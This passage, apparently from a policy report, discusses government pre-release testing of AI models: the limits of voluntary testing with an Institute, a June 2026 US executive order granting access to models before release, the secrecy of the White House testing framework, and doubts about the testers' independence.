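A company that cooperates may give the Institute material that it would fight to keep from an enforcement agency. But a developer can refuse a test, limit its scope or release the model before the Institute has finished. A requirement that developers give the Institute a fixed testing period before release would be easy to enforce, even if ministers weren't ready to set a pass mark.

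In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the Code suggests for most tests, but the access period could be shorter. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice, since it has used export controls against one developer and asked another to limit a release.

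The White House has kept the terms of its AI testing framework secret. More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked it to publish the framework, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Officials have good reason to keep test questions and details of weaknesses secret, but less reason to withhold how long they test a model, which risks they examine and what happens if they find a serious problem.

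The testers' independence is also in doubt. The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is formally an independent division, but a White House office recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Coordination between agencies can be harmless, but without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether the government delayed a model because of its test results or because of a political dispute with its developer.
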